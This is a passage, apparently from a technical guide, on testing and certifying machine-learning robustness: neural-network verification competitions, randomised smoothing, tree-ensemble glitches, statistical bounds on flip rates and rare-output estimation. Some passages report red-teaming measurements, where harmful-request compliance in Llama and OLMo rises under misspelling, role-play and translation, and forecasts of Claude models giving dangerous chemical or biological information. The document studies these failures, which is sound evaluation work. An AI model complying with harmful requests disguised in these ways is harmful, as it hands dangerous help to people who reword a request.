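1. Use one input x between 0 and 1 for each true-or-false variable. The term "x" has the value x, and "not x" has the value 1 − x.
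2. For each clause, add a neuron that computes max(0, 1 − the sum of its three terms). If every variable is 0 or 1, this is 0 when at least one term is true and 1 when all three are false.
3. To exclude fractions, compute x − max(0, 2x − 1) for each variable. This is zero only when x is 0 or 1.
4. Ask whether any input makes all of these quantities zero.

The region contains an input that causes a flip exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly. Verification is also no harder than solving these puzzles, because once someone proposes which neurons are on, a computer can quickly check the remaining linear problem.

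The theorem concerns the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four tools solved all 100 networks built from such puzzles, with up to 100 variables.

### How large a network can be

Eleven teams entered 13 tools in the 2026 competition, up from eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track. The table shows its results on six sets of networks.

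| Networks | Parameters | Input numbers | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
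| VGG-16 photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network, but some of its cases allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet the winner left more than a third of their cases undecided, even though each pixel value could change by only one shade. The winner's developers proposed the vision transformer cases. They had already removed those that a simple method could prove and those in which an attack found a flip, so the rest were unusually hard.

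Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. Ladner and colleagues caution that this set may not expose false proofs, because it contains few known flips. ACT also returned ten wrong verdicts on other sets, so its transformer results need independent confirmation.

Developers can train a network so that proofs about it are easier, but this usually lowers its accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, one such network correctly classified 83.5% of ordinary test images and had a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of up to two shades. A network trained for changes of up to eight shades correctly classified 57.2% and had a certified accuracy of 35.5%.

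Time limits also make these figures uncertain. For a wider version of the two-shade network, 14.3% of checks reached the limit of 1,000 seconds. Its certified accuracy was 60.3%, but it would be 74.6% if every unfinished check ended in a proof. These results therefore don't show whether it is more or less robust than the narrower network. Across six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks timed out, and running those checks to the limit would take about 35 days on one machine.

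Verifiers have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong verdict or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and even the winner had one such result. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but it is harder to check a claim that none exists. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that other software can verify. Until then, a tester should run two independent tools on the most important cases.

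### Certifying a noisy vote

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's internals. It turns a classifier f into a new classifier g, which returns the class that f gives most often for noisy copies of the input:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + noise) = c)

The noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ in every input number. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the top class has a probability of at least p, and p is above 0.5, no change with a Euclidean length below

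R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter g's answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.2816 and the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.2816, or about 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst case. Among all classifiers that assign the top class to a share p of the noisy copies, the easiest to flip has a flat boundary at distance σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the input. If the input moves to that boundary, half the noisy copies fall on each side and the top class loses its majority.

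A tester can't know p exactly, so they run f on many noisy copies and use a lower confidence limit for p. If about 930 of 1,000 copies receive the same class, the limit at 99.9% confidence is about 0.9. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so about ten in 10,000 could be wrong.

Testing more copies increases the radius slowly. Even if all 1,000 copies agree, the limit is 0.993 and the radius is 1.23. With 100,000 copies that all agree, the radius is only 1.9.

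The guarantee applies to g, so the original classifier can still flip within the radius. To have the guarantee in use, a system must run the noisy vote for each answer. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the classifier less accurate unless its developers trained it on noisy inputs. The radius can also sound larger than it is, since a change of length 0.64 spread evenly over all the values in a 224 × 224 colour image moves each value by less than half a step on the 0–255 scale.

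The method's great advantage is that it works with any classifier that a tester can run, whatever its size or design.

### Glitches in tree ensembles

Banks, hospitals and factories often use ensembles of decision trees, which add up the outputs of many trees. Each tree compares one feature at a time with a fixed number, called a split point, until it reaches a constant output. The total can therefore change only when a feature crosses a split point, and any change is a jump.

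Many of those jumps are legitimate, as with the lender's threshold in the first section. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, look for a more suspicious pattern, in which the output switches one way and then back as a single feature rises steadily. They call three inputs x⁻, x and x⁺, in rising order of that feature and otherwise identical, a glitch if the output at x is below both of the others or above both. The size of the glitch is

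min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)|) / (x⁺ − x⁻)

This is a slope quotient that uses the smaller of the two jumps. In a breast-cancer model, raising a measure of dents in cell outlines from 0.0507 to 0.0526 and then to 0.0539 changed the estimated likelihood of cancer from 0.80 to 0.29 and then back up to 0.71. Three cancer specialists confirmed this was an anomaly.

However, no real patient could have the values in that example, because the other features include a negative standard error (−0.6). A search over all inputs will return such cases unless the tester limits each feature to its valid range and enforces any known relationships between features.

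A glitch needs at least one split point on each side of x. A single tree that splits twice on the same feature can produce one, although Chandra and colleagues state that the two points must belong to different trees. A tester who skips features that only one tree uses can therefore miss glitches.

Deciding whether a tree ensemble has a glitch above a given size is NP-complete, even when no tree is more than four levels deep. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether one set of inputs can satisfy every clause of a logical formula. Each clause becomes a pair of trees, and an extra feature activates one tree of each pair at low values, the other at high values, and neither in between. As this feature increases, the output falls from the number of clauses to zero and rises all the way back only if one set of inputs satisfies them all.

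The tool Vikriti uses a constraint solver to search for glitches. It found them in all 15 models tested, which had between 4 and 1,000 trees. The minimum size was only 0.001, with features scaled from 0 to 1, so some of these glitches may be too slight to matter. The largest, 2.66, was in a 500-tree model of steel-plate defects.

The search for the largest glitch reached its limit of 5,000 seconds on five models, including the two largest, which had 1,000 trees, with depths of 4 and 5 and more than 350 features each. A result from an unfinished search can be far below the maximum. On what appears to be the breast-cancer model from the example above, the search had found a glitch of size 0.1 when time ran out. The glitch in that example has a size of at least 0.42 on the same scale, because its smaller jump is 0.42 and the scaled inputs can't be more than 1 apart.

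Glitches are rarer than ordinary flips. An existing tool found 258 flips near 2,200 test points of one classifier. For 35 of them, nearby training examples had different labels, so the flip may have been correct. For another 137, the nearby training examples all had the same label, so those flips are suspicious. Vikriti found 34 glitches near the same kind of sample, so a tester who checks only for glitches will miss most of the suspicious flips. A glitch can also be correct, for example if a moderate dose of a drug works better than a low or a high one.

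### Certificates for text

The permitted edits to a text are finite in number, so a tester could certify an input by running the system on every permitted version. This is practical for the 100 single-word substitutions in the customer-message example, but not for millions of combinations.

Interval bounds can cover every combination of word substitutions at once. For each word, the tester finds the smallest box that contains the vectors of the word and its permitted substitutes, then propagates the boxes through the network to bound its output. Robin Jia and colleagues used this approach in 2019. Because the boxes also contain points that match no word, the bounds may fail to rule out a flip even when no combination of permitted substitutions causes one.

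Such proofs can be narrow, as with the sentence classifiers in the 2026 competition. A language model converts each sentence into a vector, and a network with only about 4,000 parameters classifies it. The benchmark's designers reworded each sentence and drew a box around the resulting vectors. The winner proved that 418 of the 1,080 boxes contained no flip and found a counterexample in each of the other 662.

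These results apply only to the small network and the box, not to the language model that produces the vectors. A counterexample may not correspond to any real sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

Smoothing can be applied to whole text classifiers by using random edits instead of noise. *CluCERT* (2025) masks some words and replaces them with similar ones, then takes the class predicted most often. *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes words at random and certifies, with a stated error probability, that the predicted class stays the same for up to a certain number of edits.

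At a fixed deletion rate q, all r words that an attacker edits are deleted with probability q^r, and the remaining text is then the same as it would have been without the edits. The top class can lose at most 1 − q^r in probability. If it starts with at least 0.95 and must stay above 0.5, q^r has to exceed 0.55. Deleting 90% of words certifies up to five edits, since 0.9^5 is about 0.59. But a 50-word review then shrinks to about five words, from which the classifier must still find the right class 95% of the time. With a deletion rate of 50%, a starting probability of 0.95 doesn't certify even one edit.

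A certificate that covers all edits up to a given number also covers edits that change the meaning. Adding "not" to a film review is one edit, and it often reverses the sentiment. In those cases, a certificate that the answer stays the same would prove that the classifier is wrong on one of the two versions.

The amount of computation required is another obstacle. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes proxy certificates that require less computation than a standard procedure, which runs the model about 2,000 times for each input. Their guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over inputs rather than for each one.

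*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports results on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. The method certified the next token in 40% of 50 samples at a radius of 0.002 around the vectors that represent the text. A less cautious setting gave 54% but produced some false certificates. The researchers removed these by raising a safety factor from 1.5 to 2, and then found none in 150 tests on GPT-2. This is good evidence but not a strict proof, because the safety factor rests on tests. Replacing a word moves its vector much farther than 0.002, so these certificates don't cover even one substitution.

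For some language-model certificates, a tester draws prompts at random from a stated population and calculates a confidence limit on the share of that population that fails. This works on closed models of any size, but it doesn't rule out a flip for any particular prompt because the limit allows for some failures.

None of these methods comes close to certifying the free-form answers of a deployed frontier model. An open model with 100 billion parameters is about 800 times larger than GPT-2, and outsiders can't inspect the weights of closed models. Long answers also require hundreds of token choices, any of which could flip. For the foreseeable future, testers can more realistically certify the small filters and routers around such a model.

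### How rounding can invalidate a proof

Most verifiers analyze the network in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds at every step. A proof that the margin stays above zero can therefore fail on a real computer. For example, if rounding can shift each of two scores by up to 0.01, a proven margin of 0.015 is not enough, because the margin can shrink by 0.02.

In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found that a network misclassified some images inside regions that an exact verifier had certified as safe.

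The competition's organisers face the same difficulty when they check counterexamples. In 2026 they ran each one in a fixed software environment and gave full points if the output came within 0.0001 of violating the rule. Within that margin, two tools can both receive full points on the same case, one for a proof and the other for a counterexample.

A tester can reduce the risk from rounding error in two ways. The tester can use a verifier that rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that its ranges include the error. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. The tester can also require a proven margin larger than the greatest possible rounding error. Either way, the analysis has to match the number format and order of operations in use, so a certified network needs a new proof if it is converted from 32 to 16 bits.

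### When a proof is worth its cost

A proof is most useful when a flip would be very harmful, the tester can define the perturbation set exactly, and the model will stay unchanged for a long time. Aircraft collision avoidance meets all three conditions, and its networks are small. A chatbot updated every few weeks meets at most one of them.

A tester should run a gradient search before attempting a proof, since a single flip makes the proof impossible. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the 2026 competition, ran such a search and then computed linear bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but completed only 27% as many proofs. Simple tools are therefore enough to find most violations in these tests, but proving that there are none takes much more work.

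| System | Method to try | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Small network with a few numerical inputs | Branch and bound or a constraint solver | Some cases may never finish |
| Tree ensemble | Exact search over the split points | Impossible inputs, unless the tester excludes them |
| Image classifier with up to a few million parameters | Training for easier proofs, then linear bounds with branch and bound | Lower accuracy and very small certified changes |
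| Larger classifier that the tester can only run | Randomised smoothing | Many runs for every answer |
| Language model that writes free text | Paired tests and search, with proofs only for small filters around the model | No certificate for the answers themselves |

Each certificate should come with the exact model file, the input, the perturbation set, the number format and the version of the verifier. The tester should also report how many inputs the verifier couldn't decide, because leaving them out makes the share of certified inputs look higher than it is.

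## Estimating what the tests missed and deciding when to stop

Testing a random sample of real inputs can support a claim about how often the system will flip on untried inputs, even if no test finds a flip. Certificates and searches don't show this, because a certificate covers one input at a time and a search reports only the flips it finds.

### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose each use of a system has the same probability p of a flip. The chance that n independent paired tests all come out clean is

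(1 − p)^n

If the true flip rate is 1%, the chance of finding no flips in 300 pairs is 4.9%. A tester who finds none in 300 pairs can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the flip rate is at most about 1%. A rate of 1% would still mean 10,000 flips in a million uses.

A tester needs more than ln α / ln(1 − τ) clean tests to rule out a flip rate of τ or more with a probability α of being wrong. *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to plan sample sizes. At 95% confidence, the formula gives the following numbers.

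| Flip rate to rule out | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

If no test produces a flip, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of tests. Flips raise the limit, to about 1.6% for one flip in 300 tests and 2.6% for three.

These limits hold only if the questions and edits are a random sample of what the system will receive in use. They also apply to the average flip rate over that population, not to the rate in each group. If 5% of users write in Spanish, 300 tests include about 15 of their questions, and 15 tests without a flip are consistent with a flip rate of up to 18% in that group.

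The tests must also be independent. Ten rewordings of each of 30 questions make 300 pairs, but if all the rewordings of a question tend to flip together, they give little more information than 30 tests, for which the limit is 9.5%. The model must stay the same too. If a tester finds a flip and repairs the system, the other 299 results can't be counted as clean tests of the repaired system, because they came from the system before the repair. Finally, the comparison must catch every flip. If a script misses one in five, the limit rises from 1% to 1.25%.

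### Why inputs from a search do not count

The share of inputs that fail in a directed search depends on how good the search is. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that automated red teaming, in which software searches for harmful outputs, shows where and how a model fails but not how likely those failures are. A search that finds no failures can't count as a set of passed tests either, because it may have tried the wrong inputs.

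A biased sample can count if the tester knows exactly how biased it is. This is importance sampling. If an input x has probability p(x) in real use and q(x) in the test, the estimated flip rate is

(1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the inputs that flipped

Suppose one question in 10,000 refers to a table, and the tester makes such questions half of a 1,000-question test. Each table question then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 50 of them flip and no other question does, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one in 100,000. But each ordinary question has a weight of about 2, so a single flip among them would raise the estimate to 0.2%, 200 times higher. The method also misses any failure on inputs that the test never draws.

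Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply importance sampling to a language model's varied answers to a single prompt. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

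They also found that harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A paired test that runs each version of the prompt once would usually miss such a change. If the probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, both versions will almost always get a safe answer.

Ordinary repeated sampling also revealed rare failures. Angell and colleagues sent Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. At temperature 0, the model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A language model judged the answers, and if it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if every answer were safe. The judge's true error rate may be lower, since only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B had a flagged answer.

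### Multilevel splitting

A tester would need about 100 million random tests to measure a one-in-a-million failure rate to within 10%. Multilevel splitting reaches such failures in stages, by treating a one-in-a-million event as six successive one-in-ten events. It needs a score that rises as an input gets closer to failure, such as the margin with its sign reversed:

1. Draw 1,000 random inputs from a stated population and score them.
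2. Set a threshold that the top 10% reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 inputs again.
4. Change each copy at random several times. Reject any change that takes it below the threshold, and accept the others at rates that keep the copies distributed like the original population above that threshold.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches the point of failure.
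6. Multiply the shares that survived each stage.

If the scores follow a standard normal distribution and failure starts at 4.75, the thresholds fall near 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75. The estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With ten changes per copy, the procedure takes about 51,000 runs. If the copies were independent, the standard error would be about 23% of the estimate. Random testing would need about 18 million runs to match that precision. In practice, copies of the same survivor remain similar, so the error is larger.

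The method fails if the score doesn't show that a failure is near. Suppose one kind of failure occurs on one input in a million and becomes more likely as the margin shrinks. Another kind is ten times as common but occurs suddenly on ordinary-looking inputs, for example because of a glitch token. The first 1,000 inputs have only a 1% chance of including the second kind, and the later stages move away from it. The tester would probably report a failure rate of one in a million when the true rate is 11 in a million.

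Webb and colleagues used splitting on image classifiers in 2019. Text is harder because it can't be changed by small continuous amounts, so Eshra and colleagues convert a short list of random numbers into a prompt. Their procedure picks the nearest token for each position, using token vectors from a second language model. Small changes to the numbers then produce related prompts, and the tester needs only the target model's answers.

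Eshra and colleagues used this method on ten open-weight models and on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, looking for extremely long answers and, in the open models, for endless repetition. As few as 200 runs were enough to produce an estimate, but the uncertainty is then large, since a single stage with 100 inputs adds a relative error of about 30%. The estimates also varied substantially with the model that supplied the token vectors. The prompts are strings of tokens rather than questions from users, so Eshra and colleagues present the results as a way to compare models, not as failure rates in use.

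### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, built a test in which the right answer is known. They fed random strings of tokens to three small transformers with one, two and four layers, and asked how often a chosen token would get the highest score. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, which they measured with 4.3 billion random inputs for each of eight kinds of string. Each method then had a budget of only 65,536 runs. They compared four:

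- Independent-token importance sampling uses gradients to find which tokens raise the target's score, then draws those tokens more often.
- Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling changes one token at a time and favours whole strings that give the target a high score, so it can find combinations of tokens that work together.
- Quadratic logit decomposition splits the model's final internal vector into two uncorrelated parts. Combining every first part with every second part turns 65,536 real vectors into 4.3 billion artificial ones.
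- A simple baseline fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's score and the top score, and reads the probability from the tail.

Both importance sampling methods did better than the decomposition. Of the two, the independent-token method did better on the smaller models and Metropolis–Hastings on the larger ones, probably because tokens interact more in larger models. The normal curve was barely better than guessing the same probability every time.

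That ranking depends on how errors count. For a true probability p and an estimate q, Wu and Hilton used the loss

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, so each method's results were adjusted with a formula fitted to the known probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that testers would not have those probabilities in practice. Without the adjustment, both kinds of importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because they found no input that produced those tokens.

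Parulekar and Liu applied multilevel splitting to the internal vectors of the same three models. Their estimates were less biased than those of the decomposition, which tended to be too high, but their errors varied more from token to token. A tester who mainly wants to avoid missing a danger may therefore prefer the decomposition. Splitting sometimes gave estimates that were far too low for strings of hexadecimal characters, where the assumed distribution of internal vectors was wrong. It can also reach internal vectors that no real text produces.

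The measured probabilities used as true values are uncertain too. A one-in-a-billion token should be the output for only about four of 4.3 billion inputs, so its measured probability has a standard error of about 48%. All these experiments used tiny models, random strings and a single output token. Nobody has shown that the methods can estimate how often an edit flips a complete answer.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest inputs

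Another approach predicts how bad the worst input in a large population will be from the worst inputs in a small sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, first estimate, for each prompt, the probability p that the model's answer shows an unwanted behaviour. They convert it to the score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme-value theory describes the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a high score falls along a straight line:

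ln(share above ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 typically has a probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of the probability goes from −6 to −4, so its size falls by a third. The line predicts that its size will fall by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

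| Number of prompts | Predicted probability for the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |

They tested this on prompts that asked several Claude models for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

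With only ten points, one unusual prompt can tilt the fitted line. The small sample may also contain no prompts of the worst kind, and the line cannot predict a separate cluster of failures that follows a different pattern. Jones and colleagues did not test populations more than about a thousand times larger than the sample, or users who change their behaviour over time. A tester could apply the same fit to the probability that a random edit flips the answer to each question, but this use is untested.

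### Responsiveness verification

An average flip rate can hide people for whom the system never changes its answer, or changes it too easily. Cheon and colleagues therefore measure the responsiveness of each prediction, which is the probability that a permitted change to the input leads to a specified output. The tester writes down which features can change, in which direction, and what else changes as a result. For example, if a person's number of past arrests drops to zero, so must the number of past felonies. A program then draws random changes that obey these rules, and the tester runs the model on each changed input.

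A single sample that reaches the specified output shows that the prediction can change. The share of samples that reach it is an estimate of how often the prediction changes, and a statistical test shows whether that rate is above or below a chosen limit. If the specified output is a range of scores, the same method estimates how often the score reaches that range.

In a test on credit data, where the researchers could check every possible change, 30 samples per person gave an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The test detected 88% of the predictions that were too unresponsive, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

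Cheon and colleagues found failures in both directions:

- A model trained on records of 29,400 people released from prison in New York predicted who would be arrested again. For 17.3% of those it expected to be arrested, the prediction stayed the same in practically every case, even when the sampled changes cleared their criminal history. The model relied heavily on age at release and a record of drug abuse.
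- A simplified description of what bot accounts can change suggested that none could trick a particular bot detector. With the exact rules, 57.1% of its predictions were open to manipulation.
- OLMo 2 7B complied with 22.7% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of four language models. With misspelled requests, the rate rose by 31.7 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B started at 27.7% but stayed below 40% under misspelling, role-play and translation into Chinese or French.

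As the bot detector example shows, the results depend heavily on the perturbation set. By default, the probabilities treat all permitted changes as equally likely, so a responsiveness of 2% does not mean that 2% of users will see a change. Checking every input separately also requires many runs, since showing that 1,000 predictions are practically fixed takes 299 samples each, or 299,000 runs in total.

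### When to stop testing

A tester who decides when to stop by looking at the results can easily reach a false conclusion. Suppose the true flip rate is 1% and the tester keeps drawing batches of 300 until one has no flips. Each batch has a 4.9% chance of having none, so the chance of a false pass within ten batches is about 40%.

Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, lets a tester check after every result without this problem. The tester picks a good flip rate p0 and a bad one p1, and keeps a running total that starts at zero. A flip adds ln(p1/p0), and a clean test adds ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)), which is negative. For error rates of 5% in each direction, the system fails when the total reaches 2.94 and passes when it reaches −2.94.

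With p0 = 0.2% and p1 = 1%, a flip adds 1.61 to the score and a clean test subtracts 0.008. The system passes after 366 tests without a flip, and each flip delays a pass by about 200 tests. It fails if two flips occur within the first 36 tests. If the test budget runs out before the system passes or fails, the result is inconclusive.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses these three verdicts to test agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with outside software. Agents often behave differently when they repeat a task, so a single pass or failure is weak evidence of how reliable they are. If an agent must succeed 90% of the time and succeeds in 18 of 20 runs, the correct verdict is "inconclusive", because the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 70% to 97%.

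He estimates that detecting a 10-point fall in the success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, which would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for 50 scenarios at $5 to $15 a run. In his experiments on five models and three scenarios, Wald's test reduced the number of runs by 78%. However, the 7,605 runs cost only $227, or about 3 cents each, so the agents were much simpler than those in his cost estimate. He also reports savings of up to 100% from analysing recordings of earlier runs, but recordings can only reveal faults in the version that produced them, not how a new model will behave.

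No comparable rule exists for ending a search. A tester can decide to stop when new runs produce only kinds of flips already found, but this is not evidence that no other kinds exist. For a random sample, the Good–Turing estimate is a better guide. The chance that the next test reveals a new kind of flip is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests. If 2,000 tests reveal four kinds and two of them appear only once, the chance is about 0.1%.

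### What laws and standards require

None of the main rules sets a maximum flip rate. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, and developers must take measures against inputs designed to cause mistakes. Article 9 requires developers to choose their own metrics and probabilistic thresholds in advance and test against them. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must describe known circumstances that may affect the system's robustness, so they should cover any known cliff.

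These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. The second, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods to check properties such as stability within a region. The committee also began a third part, on statistical methods. The two published parts describe how to assess robustness, but users set their own pass mark.

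Aviation guidance is more specific about what to check. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to verify a trained model's stability across its whole operating range and its robustness in adverse conditions. The paper sets no numerical limit for either. Designers of large aircraft must meet a numerical target for the aircraft as a whole, showing that a catastrophic failure is no more likely than about one in a billion per flight hour. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, so designers also depend on analysis, backup systems and limits on what a learned component may do.

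### A complete plan for a document-answering system

Suppose a company has a system that answers employees' questions about leave, expenses and other policies. It retrieves five passages from the company's documents and gives them to a language model. If the question names a document, it supplies the whole document instead. The tester can afford 10,000 runs and writes down two requirements before starting:

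- A harmless edit (a typo, an extra space or a rewording) should turn a correct answer into a wrong one for less than 1% of questions.
- After an edit that should change the answer, such as a different year, the system should keep its old answer less than 3% of the time.

Both limits must hold at 95% confidence. The table shows how the tester divides the budget, with invented but plausible results.

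| Stage | Tests | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold checks | Pad prompts and force each choice in the inventory | 500 | Swapping the fifth and sixth passages can change the answer |
| Random questions, harmless edits | 1,000 questions: original, rerun and one edited version | 3,000 | 14 correct answers become wrong after the edit, 3 on the rerun |
| Random questions, edits that should change the answer | 300 of the same questions | 300 | 12 answers stay the same |
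| High-risk questions | 500 pairs with nearly tied passages | 1,000 | 27 flips |
| Length scale | 200 questions at six document lengths | 1,200 | Accuracy is 89% at 32,000 tokens, 71% at 48,000 and 52% at 64,000 |
| Search over rewordings | Greedy search from 20 questions | 2,000 | 15 flips |
| Repeat runs | 35 distinct flips from the two previous kinds of directed test, ten runs per version | 700 | 24 flips confirmed |
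| Final test after repairs | 500 new harmless pairs and 300 new edits that should change the answer | 1,300 | 1 flip and 2 unchanged answers |

Only the random questions count toward the flip rate. Fourteen flips in 1,000 give an upper limit of 2.2%, so the system fails the first requirement. It also fails the second, because 12 unchanged answers in 300 is already 4%. The tester now reads the failures to find their causes. Nine of the 14 flips involve documents longer than 32,000 tokens, although only 120 of the 1,000 questions do. Three others occur because the edit swaps two passages, and two have no clear cause. Ten of the 12 unchanged answers use a policy from the wrong year.

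### Responding to a known cliff

The developers could retrain the model, but it is often quicker to keep users away from the cliff. Here they make three changes.

They restrict the system to documents of up to 32,000 tokens. It sends questions about longer documents to the personnel department instead of answering them. This affects 12% of questions and creates a new threshold, because a question about a document one token over the limit gets no answer. But employees are more likely to notice a refusal than a wrong answer.

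They add a second check for nearly tied passages. When the fifth and sixth scores are very close, the system answers once with each passage and abstains if the answers disagree. If 6% of questions have such near ties, the check adds about 6% to the running cost. It can't catch an error that both answers share.

They also add a simple program that compares the year in the question with the year on the retrieved policy. If the two differ, the system searches again.

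The repaired system needs to be tested on new random questions, because the developers designed the repairs around the old failures. The tester draws these from the questions that the system would now answer itself, and sets the pass marks in advance at no more than one flip in 500 pairs and no more than three unchanged answers in 300. A system with a true flip rate of 1% would meet the first mark only 4% of the time, but even a good system, with a rate of 0.2%, would miss it 26% of the time. A larger final test would reduce that risk.

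The repaired system passes both. The tester stops, and reports the result with its limits:

> We tested 500 randomly chosen employee questions from the past three months, each with one typo, extra space or rewording. One correct answer became wrong. At 95% confidence, such edits cause this error in less than 1% of questions. In a separate test of 300 edits that should have changed the answer, the system kept its old answer twice, so the rate of this error is at most 2.1% at the same confidence level. These results apply to the current model, settings and document collection, and to documents of up to 32,000 tokens. They do not cover deliberate attacks, other kinds of edit or new kinds of question. The appendix lists wording changes from a separate search that still cause errors.

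Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence that both hold is at least 90%. The report should also state how many questions the system refused, since a system can meet almost any limit on errors by refusing often enough.

The result no longer applies once the model, tokenizer, retrieval software or document collection changes. After each update, the tester should first rerun the known flips and the affected rows of the threshold inventory. These tests show whether old faults have returned, but they don't measure the new flip rate. To check that rate, the tester can run Wald's test on new random questions, which requires at least 366 pairs with the settings above.

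A model hosted by an outside company may change without notice. Bhardwaj describes a hypothetical case in which a silent update cuts an agent's accuracy from 93% to 71%. Running the same 50 questions every night would reveal a fall of that size, which is about six standard errors. Detecting a fall of two or three points would take a much larger sample.
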